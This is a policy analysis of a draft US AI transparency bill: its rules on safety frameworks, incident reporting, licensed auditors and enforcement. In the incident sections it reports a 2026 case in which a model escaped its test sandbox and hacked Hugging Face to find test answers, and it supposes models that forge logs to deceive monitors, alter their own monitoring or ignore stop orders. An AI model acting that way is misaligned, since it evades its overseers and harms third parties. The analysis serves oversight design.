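The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce address this by making rules on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of everything that section 111 requires developers to publish or submit. Bullock sees this as a major advantage over the state laws, because Commerce has decades of experience writing technical rules. New York's financial regulator has some similar authority, but he doubts the regulator could use it as rigorously against software companies in California.

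A rule might require every framework to name, for each category of catastrophic risk, the company's tests, the result that would trigger safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. The passages on risk in xAI's June framework would not meet that requirement. A company could still choose a foolish threshold, but it would have to publish it, so its auditor and everyone else could criticize it.

The draft also allows rules on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Read broadly, this could let Commerce set the risk thresholds itself, which would turn a disclosure law into one that dictates how safe a model has to be. That would satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation, which insists that developers should not be the only ones setting the safety standards that bind them.

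Developers would almost certainly challenge such a rule in court, and they might win. Bullock notes, in discussing the audit provisions, that judges have become sceptical of agencies that interpret their rulemaking powers broadly. Rules about the quality of documents rest on much clearer language, so Commerce would be wise to start with those.

Commerce might also issue no rules. The draft tells the Secretary to write whatever rules are "necessary" but sets no deadline, and the power to do so would expire after three years. If the Secretary decided that no quality rule was necessary, a company could publish something like xAI's framework and probably comply, at least formally. The sponsors' later bill would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and criteria for modifications, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*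 (2026).

### Is the tested model the one that people use?

Even a detailed transparency report is useful only if it describes the model the public gets, which section 111 does not guarantee. During training, a company saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. It could test one checkpoint, train the model for another three weeks, and release the result. This could happen without any dishonesty, because thorough tests take time and a company in a hurry may start them before the model is finished. But the extra training can change what the model is able to do, and the report would identify the model only by details such as its release date and languages, which would be the same for both versions. The government's main recourse would be the ban on false statements, and it would have to prove that the company knew its report was misleading.

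Critics of the draft propose that developers register a fingerprint of the tested weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, perhaps 64 of them, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. An auditor could later check the registered string against the weights in use.

Companies rarely run exactly the file that came out of training. For example, they often round the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs faster and costs less. The rounded version has a different fingerprint from the original, even if it behaves almost identically. A workable rule would therefore also need records linking each version in use to a registered original. The software that prepares models for release could generate these records automatically, so the cost should be low.

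Fingerprints would not cover everything that affects safety. Both of xAI's frameworks, for instance, count filters and system prompts (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message) among the company's safeguards. A company can change either without changing the weights, so the fingerprint would stay the same. Registration would still be useful because it would easily settle whether the company had tested the weights it released.

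### Releases that nobody can reverse

The draft would allow a developer to publish a transparency report at the same time as the model. This is tolerable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the model if an outside researcher reads the report and finds a serious mistake. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, people download and copy them immediately, and the developer can't get them back.

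Critics suggest a waiting period modeled on merger law. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. An AI developer would publish its report, or send it to CAISI, a month before releasing the weights.

A waiting period is useful only if someone can act during it. Antitrust officials use the waiting period before a merger to decide whether to ask a court to block it. CAISI would have no comparable power over a model, but the Attorney General could seek an injunction if the report left out something the law required or if the release would violate the developer's own framework. Applying the waiting period to every update of every model would be expensive and would delay every change, including safety fixes. If it applied only to the release of weights, most launches could go ahead as before.

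The possibility of an injunction also partly answers a third objection, that nothing in the draft can stop a release. A developer that has promised not to release a model above a certain threshold must keep the promise, and a court could order it to. But no official could veto a model, however alarming its test results. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, describes even that later bill as "still a visibility bill at heart". A court's power to stop a release would depend on what the developer had promised, so a cautious company would be easier to stop than a careless one. Rules on minimum quality would narrow that difference.

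One can make a respectable case for requiring only disclosure. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require companies to write and follow safety frameworks before deploying their models, much as the draft would. Anthropic has an interest here, since it already writes such documents and a disclosure rule would burden it less than it would some rivals, but the case does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

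The best argument for requiring disclosure rather than government approval is that safety tests can be unreliable. xAI acknowledged in its December framework that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and that realistic tests are hard to build. An official with the power to approve releases would have to rely on those same tests, and might block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. If the official approved a dangerous model, the company could later point to the government's approval. Disclosure lets outsiders find flaws in the tests, and lets companies adopt better ones without waiting for a change in the law.

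That seems right for models that a company can withdraw. It is much less convincing for published weights, because learning from a bad release does not help much when nobody can undo it. A 30-day wait before release would be a small burden and would give other people a chance to find the mistake first.

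## What would developers have to report when something goes wrong?

Section 111 of the draft would require every frontier developer to tell the government, usually within 15 days, if someone steals a model's weights or a safeguard stops working. This requirement would also cover models the developer has never released.

### What counts as an incident

The draft defines a critical safety incident as any of three events. One is accessing, modifying, or exfiltrating (copying out) a frontier model's weights without authorization. This would include a spy downloading the weights, an insider secretly retraining the model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and an engineer opening a folder containing the weights without permission, even if the engineer took nothing. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, would not count because the rival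 never accesses the weights.

Another trigger is "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The draft does not define a failure or set a minimum size for one, which is a problem because small failures happen all the time. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals and filters. Suppose the invented developer Dogwood handles a billion requests a day and its safeguards wrongly let through one in a million. Read literally, the draft would make each of those 1,000 daily failures a critical safety incident.

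The sponsors can't have meant that. Bullock summarizes the non-theft incidents as those in which a model "does something scary that seems catastrophic-risk-ish", which is probably close to what they intended, but the text has no such limit. The Commerce Department might add one under its general rulemaking power, though the draft doesn't list this definition among the specific topics for rulemaking. It would be safer for Congress to limit the trigger to failures that significantly increase a catastrophic risk.

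The remaining trigger is loss of control of a model, which the draft also leaves undefined. A model that copies itself to a server its developer cannot reach is clearly out of control. A coding agent that keeps working for ten minutes after an engineer tells it to stop is harder to classify. The engineer has lost control of it in the ordinary sense, but CAISI would learn little from a report on every such case.

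Developers would have to report these events even if nobody was hurt, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Under California's law, stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, according to the statute's definitions on Counsel Stack. The draft's approach is better because a thief may hold stolen weights for months before using them, and a warning is most useful during that time.

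The state laws include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring as a reportable event, but the draft does not. Some deception would still be reportable under another trigger. If Dogwood's model wrote false entries in a log and the monitoring software missed them, a risk-mitigation measure would have failed. But if the software caught the entries immediately, Dogwood would have nothing to report, because the safeguard would have worked and the company would have kept control. The attempt would still be alarming, and other companies training similar models would want to hear about it. The sponsors seem to have accepted this, since they made deception a separate trigger in the FRONTIER Act.

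### The two deadlines

A developer would have 15 days to report an incident after it "discovers" one, but the draft does not specify how certain the developer must be for that clock to start. Suppose Dogwood notices strange network traffic on March 20 and confirms on April 10 that someone copied its model's weights. Its report is due on April 4 if suspicion counts as discovery, and on April 25 if only confirmation does. Under the second reading, a developer could push back its deadline by investigating slowly. The House text of the FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by starting the clock once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. It also shortens the deadline to 72 hours, which New York and Illinois already use.

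Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report that a model has been stolen. A buyer could be running the model on its own hardware within hours, and the government might want to trace the copy before it spreads. The argument for waiting is that early reports are often wrong, and engineers who are still containing a break-in should not have to stop to write one. But the draft already allows developers to amend their reports, so a company could send a short notice within three days and correct it later.

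Developers would report incidents to CAISI through a confidential channel, which its director would have 180 days to open. If the Secretary of Commerce used all the time allowed to set up CAISI and appoint its director, the new director would have about a month left to build the channel. The draft does not explain what a developer should do about an incident before the channel opens. It could require the developer to report it once the channel opens.

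The deadline would shorten to 24 hours when an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A threat to one person would be enough, and the danger would not have to be catastrophic.

The draft requires the developer to make this urgent report to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over such incident", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff correctly notes. The official summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan and the Future of Privacy Forum's description both incorrectly name CAISI as the recipient.

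A worse problem with the wording is that it may not require developers to report the most dangerous incidents to CAISI. The 15-day duty to tell CAISI applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent risk. This could mean only that urgent incidents have a shorter deadline, but it could also mean that the report to law enforcement replaces the one to CAISI. The office with the technical staff might then never officially hear about those incidents, since nothing in the section requires law enforcement to pass the report on. The sponsors assume in their summary that CAISI would be told, so they presumably want it to be, and they could fix the text by requiring both reports.

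Finding the right law enforcement agency could take up some of the 24 hours. The FBI investigates computer crime, so it is the natural choice for a cyberattack. But if a model malfunctions while running equipment at a chemical plant in Texas, there may have been no crime. A developer in California might then have to work out which Texas police force has jurisdiction and explain frontier models to the officer on duty. A single federal contact number, answered at all hours, would be more useful.

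### What a report contains and who sees it

The draft requires little information in a report. The company must give the date of the incident, the reason it counts as a critical safety incident, and whether the incident is associated with the company's internal use of a model. California's law, as Counsel Stack prints it, also requires a short and plain statement of what happened, where the draft uses the looser phrase "information relating to such incident".

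A minimal report from Dogwood to CAISI might therefore read: "On March 1, a person without authorization copied the weights of one of our frontier models. The incident was not associated with internal use." It does not identify the model or the suspected thief, or say whether Dogwood has fixed the security flaw. Commerce could require all of those details under its power to set minimum quality, and probably should if it makes only one rule about incidents.

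Members of the public could use the same channel. A hospital whose computers a model had attacked could file a report, as could an academic who had found a serious jailbreak or an employee who thought the company was hiding something. The director would have to review every report from a developer but could choose not to review those from the public. This discretion is understandable because a public form will attract trivial complaints, but a member of the public may be the only person willing to report an incident that the developer has missed or concealed.

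CAISI would have to restrict the reports to staff with "a specific need to know" and protect them from unauthorized access. State attorneys general would receive copies only if they opted in, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes companies as reporting incidents to "federal and state regulators".

The draft doesn't make clear whether a journalist could obtain an incident report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. It exempts audit reports from FOIA but doesn't say the same of incident reports, and its broader confidentiality clause for information given to CAISI may or may not cover them. The request would probably fail anyway, because FOIA already protects confidential business information.

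Starting on January 1, 2028, the director would send Congress and the President an annual report on the incidents that CAISI had reviewed. The director would have to anonymize and combine the information and leave out anything that might compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The draft does not require anyone to publish the report. If a developer lost control of a model in February 2028, Congress might first read about it in January 2029, in a report that would not name the company.

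Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed public account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers, and companies will write more candidly if they don't expect their reports to be published. But the draft gives CAISI no duty to warn other developers, who may have the same weakness. Such a duty would be easy to add, and a warning could describe the problem without naming the company that had it.

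### Risks from a company's own use of its models

The director would have to set up a second confidential channel, on the same 180-day timetable, for large frontier developers to report catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. For example, a company might report that its newest coding agent can now alter the software that monitors it, and what the company is doing about that.

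A lab's most capable model is often one it has not released, so outsiders cannot test it. The lab's own staff may also give it far more access than customers would. An agent that helps with AI research may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and change the tools that check its work. If it misbehaves, it can do so on the systems where the company keeps its model weights and safeguards.

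The director must build this channel, but the draft neither requires developers to submit anything nor specifies how often they should. CAISI could maintain it for three years and receive nothing. A large developer would have to explain in its public framework how it manages the risks of internal use, but that explanation describes a general approach and may be a year old.

California's statute already has a channel for companies to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, although the Future of Privacy Forum treats this channel as something the draft adds to state law. The sponsors probably copied the channel but left out the duty to submit summaries, without which it is of little use. They corrected this in the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to send a summary every three months unless they agreed on another reasonable schedule with the government.

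### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. A model got out of the environment, reached a part of OpenAI's network connected to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had instructed it to escape or to attack another company.

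The incident clearly meets the loss-of-control trigger, since the model was acting on another company's computers without its developer's knowledge or permission. It also meets the trigger for failed risk-mitigation measures, because the isolated environment was such a measure and did not contain the model. The missing safeguards had not failed, since OpenAI had switched them off on purpose to measure what the models could do. The trigger for access to a frontier model's weights probably does not apply, because the model was looking for test answers and nothing suggests that anyone gained such access.

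If the draft had been law and its reporting channel had been open, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. The 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered that the model had left the test environment, even if it did not yet know where the model had gone. If it had noticed this on July 10, for example, the report would have been due on July 25. If it learned of the incident only from Hugging Face's disclosure, it went public ten days before the report would have been due. The 24-hour rule would probably not have applied, because the break-in put nobody in obvious physical danger, but it might well have applied to a similar intrusion into a hospital.

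Hugging Face would not have had to report anything, because the duty covers only a developer's own models. It could have used the public channel, but at first it would have reported what looked like an ordinary break-in by an unknown attacker. CAISI might not have connected the two events until OpenAI's report arrived.

The law's reporting rules would have given the public no information for many months, and then only what remained in an anonymized report to Congress. OpenAI would not have had to produce a new transparency report for GPT-5.6 Sol, because an escape is not a substantial modification. Everything the public learned that month came from two companies that chose to publish it. A mandatory report would matter more when a company prefers to keep quiet, particularly if the victim never works out who attacked it.

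The draft would not have required OpenAI to stop using either model, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale. CAISI could have ordered an extra audit. A court could have intervened if OpenAI had promised in its own framework to suspend a model after an escape and then failed to do so.

Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from all customers would have been hard to justify on these facts, because customers use it with its safeguards on. A temporary ban on repeating the test would have been much easier to justify. A company that has just learned that its test environment does not contain its models should have to explain what went wrong before it runs a similar experiment, but the draft gives no official the power to require this.

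### Could anyone investigate?

Critics of the FRONTIER Act, a later bill, object that it creates an office to receive incident reports but gives that office no power to investigate them. The office could not issue subpoenas or demand documents, so it would know only what developers chose to tell it. The objection largely applies to the draft too, because Section 111 requires the director to review reports but gives the director no power to question companies about them.

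For large developers, the draft would give CAISI a way to learn more than the incident report contains. After a critical safety incident, the director could order a large frontier developer to obtain an extra audit. The auditor would be entitled to access the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and CAISI could then ask for the full audit report and the supporting material. If Dogwood reported a theft in two vague sentences, an auditor could read the server logs and interview the security team, and CAISI could see the results.

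This is a real investigative power, but it is slow and indirect. The draft sets no deadline for an extra audit, and Dogwood would hire and pay the auditor. The auditor could not demand records from anyone else, so in the July case it would have needed Hugging Face to volunteer half of the evidence. Smaller developers would be outside the system. If Cedar, the invented company with $200 million in revenue, reported that somebody had accessed its weights, CAISI could ask whether they had taken a copy, but Cedar could decline to answer.

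The FBI could use all its usual powers to investigate a suspected crime, but its job is to find out whether somebody broke the law. In the July case, no human seems to have intended the break-in. The most useful questions were about engineering, such as why the test environment leaked and whether other labs use the same design.

Critics prefer the aviation model, which separates these jobs. Pilots and mechanics can send confidential reports of near misses to a programme run by NASA. To encourage reporting, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, can subpoena records and witnesses, and publishes its findings. Because it does not regulate airlines, it can also criticize the FAA, which does.

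*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) also groups frontier AI with aviation, civilian nuclear power and some life-sciences research as "security-critical" sectors, meaning they pose extreme risks to national security. It proposes a legally mandated reporting system for incidents after a model's public release. The draft also covers incidents before release, and the July case suggests that it should, since one of the models involved had not been released.

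Unlike the aviation system, the draft offers no protection to a company that reports promptly. An incident is not a violation, but a candid report might reveal that the company had broken its own framework, and the state attorneys general who received copies could sue over that, so a careful lawyer would keep the report short. Companies would also not have to tell CAISI about near misses, such as an escape attempt that a safeguard blocked, although aviation has learned a great deal from near misses.

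The comparison with aviation has limits. An airline has thousands of pilots, so their reports can be meaningfully anonymous, but a report about a frontier model comes from one of perhaps a dozen companies, and CAISI will know which. Waiving penalties for a pilot's honest mistake is also easier to defend than waiving them for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the critics' case for investigators is stronger for AI than for aviation, because a plane crash leaves wreckage in public view, while the evidence of an AI incident may consist entirely of files on the developer's own computers.

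Investigators can sometimes manage without subpoenas. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration modelled partly on the NTSB, had no power to compel evidence. Yet in 2024, with Microsoft's cooperation, it published a detailed and highly critical report on how hackers had got into the company's email service. The board existed only because of an executive order, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating another major breach. CAISI, by contrast, would be backed by a statute, though that statute would expire after three years.

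A modest amendment would deal with most of the objection. It could let CAISI demand relevant records and answers from the developer after any reported incident, whatever the developer's size, and require CAISI to publish what other companies need to know. It would be sensible to give this work to staff who play no part in referring companies for penalties, so that engineers could speak more freely to them.

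## How would the outside audits work?

Section 112 of the draft would require every large frontier developer to undergo a review every six months. Licensed auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would carry out these reviews.

### Getting a licence and finding a client

According to Bullock, CAISI's licensing rules must cover auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, the conditions for getting and losing a licence, and the minimum requirements for an audit.

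A developer that took the full year allowed for hiring an auditor would go through four reviews before Section 112 expired, and a fifth would be due on the day it expired.

The developer would choose its auditor and could hire more than one. For example, it might want one with biologists on its staff and another that specializes in computer security.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defends the use of private auditors as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". This is plausible, since a private auditor can pay its staff whatever its fees allow and can replace an outdated test without a public rulemaking. But that agility can also let it adapt quickly to what its clients want to hear.

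The idea predates the draft. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set safety goals and license private regulators to achieve them, and AI companies would have to hire one. The Future of Privacy Forum points to a closer forerunner, a 2026 Virginia bill whose early versions would have had the state license IVOs, though the version that passed only orders a study.

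### An audit and an assessment

The auditor would conduct an audit to check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor would also conduct an assessment of whether the framework and the developer's safety practices are good enough.

Suppose Dogwood has promised to add a filter to any model that outscores trained virologists. An auditor would look up the test scores and check that the filter was running on launch day. Two competent auditors should reach the same answer.

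To assess it, the auditor would have to decide whether the test is a good indicator of danger, whether a determined user could get around the filter, and whether Dogwood should act well before its model outscores virologists. Two competent auditors could easily disagree on all three questions.

A company with a framework as vague as xAI's from June 2026 could pass the audit but fail the assessment, because an assessor could object to the vagueness itself.

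According to DLA Piper, the assessment would cover the company's governance, its monitoring of risks and its response to the risks it detects, as well as the framework. The FRONTIER Act later separated compliance audits from IVO assessments, with yearly audits for large developers and IVO assessments only for the very largest.

### When do a model's benefits outweigh its risks?

The auditor would assess a developer against the draft's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if they are adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act keeps the standard and would have assessors consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risks.

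The simplest way to apply the standard is to multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the harm it would do. The model passes if

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm.

Suppose Dogwood expects its new model to bring $20 billion in benefits over the next year. The auditor is worried about one disaster, in which somebody gets past the safeguards and uses the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, which is a little below the figures that federal agencies generally use, the harm comes to $10 trillion. The model then passes if the chance of the epidemic is below

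$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

The verdict depends on who supplies the other numbers:

| Whose assumptions | Benefits | Chance of the epidemic | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood's | $20 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Pass |
| A more worried auditor's | $20 billion | 1 in 200 | $50 billion | Fail |
| An auditor who counts only the improvement over existing models | $2 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Fail |

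Nobody can measure whether the chance of something that has never happened is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. Tests can show what a model knows about viruses, but the chance of an epidemic also depends on how many people want to start one, whether they have a laboratory, and whether the police catch them first.

The benefits are almost as uncertain. If Dogwood withheld the model, most of its customers would use an older or rival one, so the third row is arguably the fairest count. Dogwood would prefer the first row, and it would also supply most of the evidence, since it has the sales forecasts, usage records and test results. The auditor could reject Dogwood's estimates but would find it hard to prove them wrong.

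An auditor could avoid the arithmetic by giving its judgment in words, but it would still be making the same assumptions, and they would be harder to find. It would be better for CAISI to use its rules on minimum requirements to set some assumptions for all auditors, such as the value of a life and whether to count benefits that customers could already get from existing models.

Even with good numbers, the standard has strange results, because it allows a more valuable model to be more dangerous. If Dogwood's model brought $1 trillion in benefits, it would pass as long as its chance of killing a million people was below 1 in 10. Few people would call that acceptable, particularly since those who died might not be those who had benefited.

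The standard also doesn't require developers to make cheap improvements. On Dogwood's own figures, the model passes with an expected loss of $10 billion. Suppose a better filter would cost $50 million and cut the chance of an epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would fall by $9 billion, but Dogwood wouldn't need to buy the filter because the model already passes.

American negligence law often handles this better, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Congress could add a similar test to the draft. The result would depend much less on disputed probabilities. For example, the $50 million filter is worth buying if it reduces the chance of the epidemic by more than 1 in 200,000, and Dogwood and its most pessimistic critic could probably agree that it does.

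### What the auditor would see and report

Developers would have to give auditors prompt access to unredacted records, but could impose reasonable security measures to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. For example, Dogwood might insist that auditors read sensitive files on Dogwood laptops in its offices. That is sensible because a list of a model's weaknesses would be valuable to a thief.

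A company could also use security as an excuse not to cooperate with the auditor. The draft discourages this by requiring the auditor to describe any limits on its work in its report, so CAISI would at least learn about them.

The report would also have to give the auditor's telephone number, the period the audit covered, what the auditor read and which methods it used. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the findings would cover the developer's compliance, the adequacy of its framework and risk monitoring, its internal controls, and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". The report would go to CAISI and to any state attorney general who had opted in. It would not have to identify the exact version of the model that the auditor examined. Critics propose including a fingerprint of the weights in transparency reports, and one would be just as useful here to identify the version.

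AI can change a lot in six months, so the draft provides for reports in between. CAISI could order an extra audit after an incident. It could also order one to verify compliance, check an earlier finding, or monitor a significant change in risk, for instance after a substantial modification. Checking earlier findings could help expose lenient auditors, especially if CAISI had a different auditor repeat the work.

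The auditor might also have to correct itself. Suppose it approves Dogwood's safeguards in January, and in March outside researchers show that the model can plan laboratory work that had seemed beyond its abilities. The auditor would then have to send CAISI a supplemental report without waiting for the next review in July. This could work well if auditors keep monitoring their clients' models between reviews, but that would cost more than two visits a year.

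### Who pays the auditor?

The developer would pay its auditor, which is the main weakness of the scheme. Bullock makes this point about Illinois's law, which also requires outside audits but has no licensing system. He expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

A small market makes this worse. If five auditors split ten companies equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. Dogwood could ask around before hiring, without having to threaten anybody.

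The draft would have CAISI write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, and revoke the licences of auditors that break them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the grounds for losing a licence as material failures of independence, obsolete methods and non-compliance. It makes sense to include obsolete methods, because a test that was difficult in 2026 may be useless for evaluating a model in 2028. Bullock thinks such rules could produce an effective auditing regime if they are administered competently, but he doubts Illinois could manage that alone.

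American financial auditing has worked in a similar way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed that law after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Sarbanes-Oxley created a board to inspect and discipline auditors, and it barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also requires managers to evaluate their company's internal controls and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to give a separate opinion on those controls.

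The draft largely follows the pattern of financial auditing and uses its term "material weakness." The developer writes its own safety plan, the auditor judges whether the plan is sound and whether the company follows it, and CAISI supervises the auditor.

The precedent is only moderately encouraging. Companies still pay their auditors, and in 2022 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed, although they tend to pick risky audits.

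AI auditors would have very little to check a company against, whereas financial auditors have detailed accounting rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out this problem in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, whose outside audits would rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". Under the draft Act, CAISI would have only a few months to start filling the same gap. If it failed, the first auditors would largely decide for themselves what a good audit is.

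Rules on conflicts and funding can stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but they leave the client free to choose a lenient auditor. Taking that choice away would be a stronger remedy. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

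Safety assessments are harder to recheck than chimney emissions, so the gains might be smaller for AI. Still, the draft already lets CAISI charge large developers fees, and Congress could let it assign the auditors and pay them from those fees.

The draft would also remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful, the risk of being sued. According to the summary from Trahan's office, which mentions no exception, IVOs would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Investors, by contrast, can sue a careless financial auditor. If an attacker used Dogwood's model to kill someone, the victim's family could still sue Dogwood under state common law, but not the auditor that had approved its safeguards.

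Some immunity is defensible because a catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, insurers would charge a small nonprofit a lot to cover that risk, and few organizations would take the job without insurance. But a cap on damages would solve the same problem while keeping auditors liable up to the cap. The FRONTIER Act makes a narrow exception to immunity for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

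Auditors would have immunity, so they would mainly fear losing their licences. But CAISI might hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only three or four auditors and that auditor's clients had nowhere else to go.

### What happens after a bad assessment?

Suppose Dogwood's auditor reports that the company has kept every promise in its framework, but that its safeguards against biological weapons are too weak. Bullock observes that the draft leaves the consequences unclear. CAISI could penalize Dogwood for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Dogwood has done neither, so it might be free to leave its safeguards as they are.

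The auditor could refer violations to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had opted in. DLA Piper notes that referral would be mandatory if the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk. But a prosecutor can only go to court over a violation, and although breaking a promise in the framework would violate Section 111, making an inadequate promise might not violate anything. The Attorney General could therefore receive an urgent, accurate warning and have no clear grounds to act on it.

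A bad assessment would still put some pressure on Dogwood, though most of it would come after the harm. CAISI could order another audit, and if the model later hurt someone, the victims' lawyers would want to show that the company had ignored a warning.

CAISI might try to close the gap by rule, for example by requiring developers to fix whatever an auditor criticizes. Bullock thinks courts might not accept this, and he wants Congress to write a clear penalty into the statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to direct one or more agencies to penalize developers that fail to adequately evaluate and address frontier risks.

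He is right that the statute needs a consequence, but an automatic fine for failing the assessment would be a mistake. The verdict can depend on whether the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000, and a company facing a large fine would fight over that number in court for years. It would also try even harder to find a friendly auditor. A better first step would be to require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations by a deadline or explain to CAISI why it won't, and to let CAISI order specific fixes if the explanation is poor.

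The sponsors have moved in this direction. Bullock reports that Trahan's office signalled that it might be willing to fix the problem in later drafts. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act gives the largest developers 14 days to describe how they will respond to an auditor's recommendations, and the auditor then has a week to say whether the response is enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

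### Outside evaluation by agreement

Some developers already let outsiders examine their models, though no federal law requires it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write while working on a problem. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. xAI did not participate.

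METR (2026) had worse terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. METR disclosed this, but a reader can't tell what an evaluator would have written without the approval requirement.

In the autumn, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

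According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

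OpenAI followed in November with more limited arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether the company's models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project in which staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

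The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. His criticism seems fair, since employees' access doesn't usually end after six weeks.

These arrangements would also be hard cases for CAISI's independence rules. Anthropic says an evaluator should own no equity in the company it evaluates. But another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025. Apollo Research offers monitoring software as well as evaluations. Neither fact shows that their work is biased, but a rule as strict as the Sarbanes-Oxley limits on consulting might force both firms to choose between selling to AI developers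 and auditing them.

The draft would improve on the voluntary agreements by giving auditors a legal right of access, even at companies that would never invite them in. The agreements inform the public better, because METR and the others write for publication, while an IVO would report mainly to CAISI. In its rules, CAISI could give IVOs the same right METR has to comment on redactions, which would not hurt a company that redacts honestly.

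Neither approach guarantees that a developer will act on what the outsiders find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

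## How would the duties be enforced, and how would whistleblowers be protected?

The draft would enforce its duties through lawsuits. CAISI could not fine anyone, although Bullock says it could penalize developers that withhold records or fail to hire an auditor. CAISI would have to refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for a civil penalty and an injunction ordering the developer to obey the law. State attorneys general who had opted in could do the same. Nobody else could sue under these sections, so a person harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws.

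A developer could break most of the rules without meaning to. The ban on false statements in transparency reports covers only those made knowingly, but the other duties in section 111 have no test of intent. A company that forgot to list a model's supported languages would be in violation.

### How large could a fine get?

The Great American AI Act draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and adds that "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation". A developer that reported a theft of model weights ten days late could therefore owe up to $10 million.

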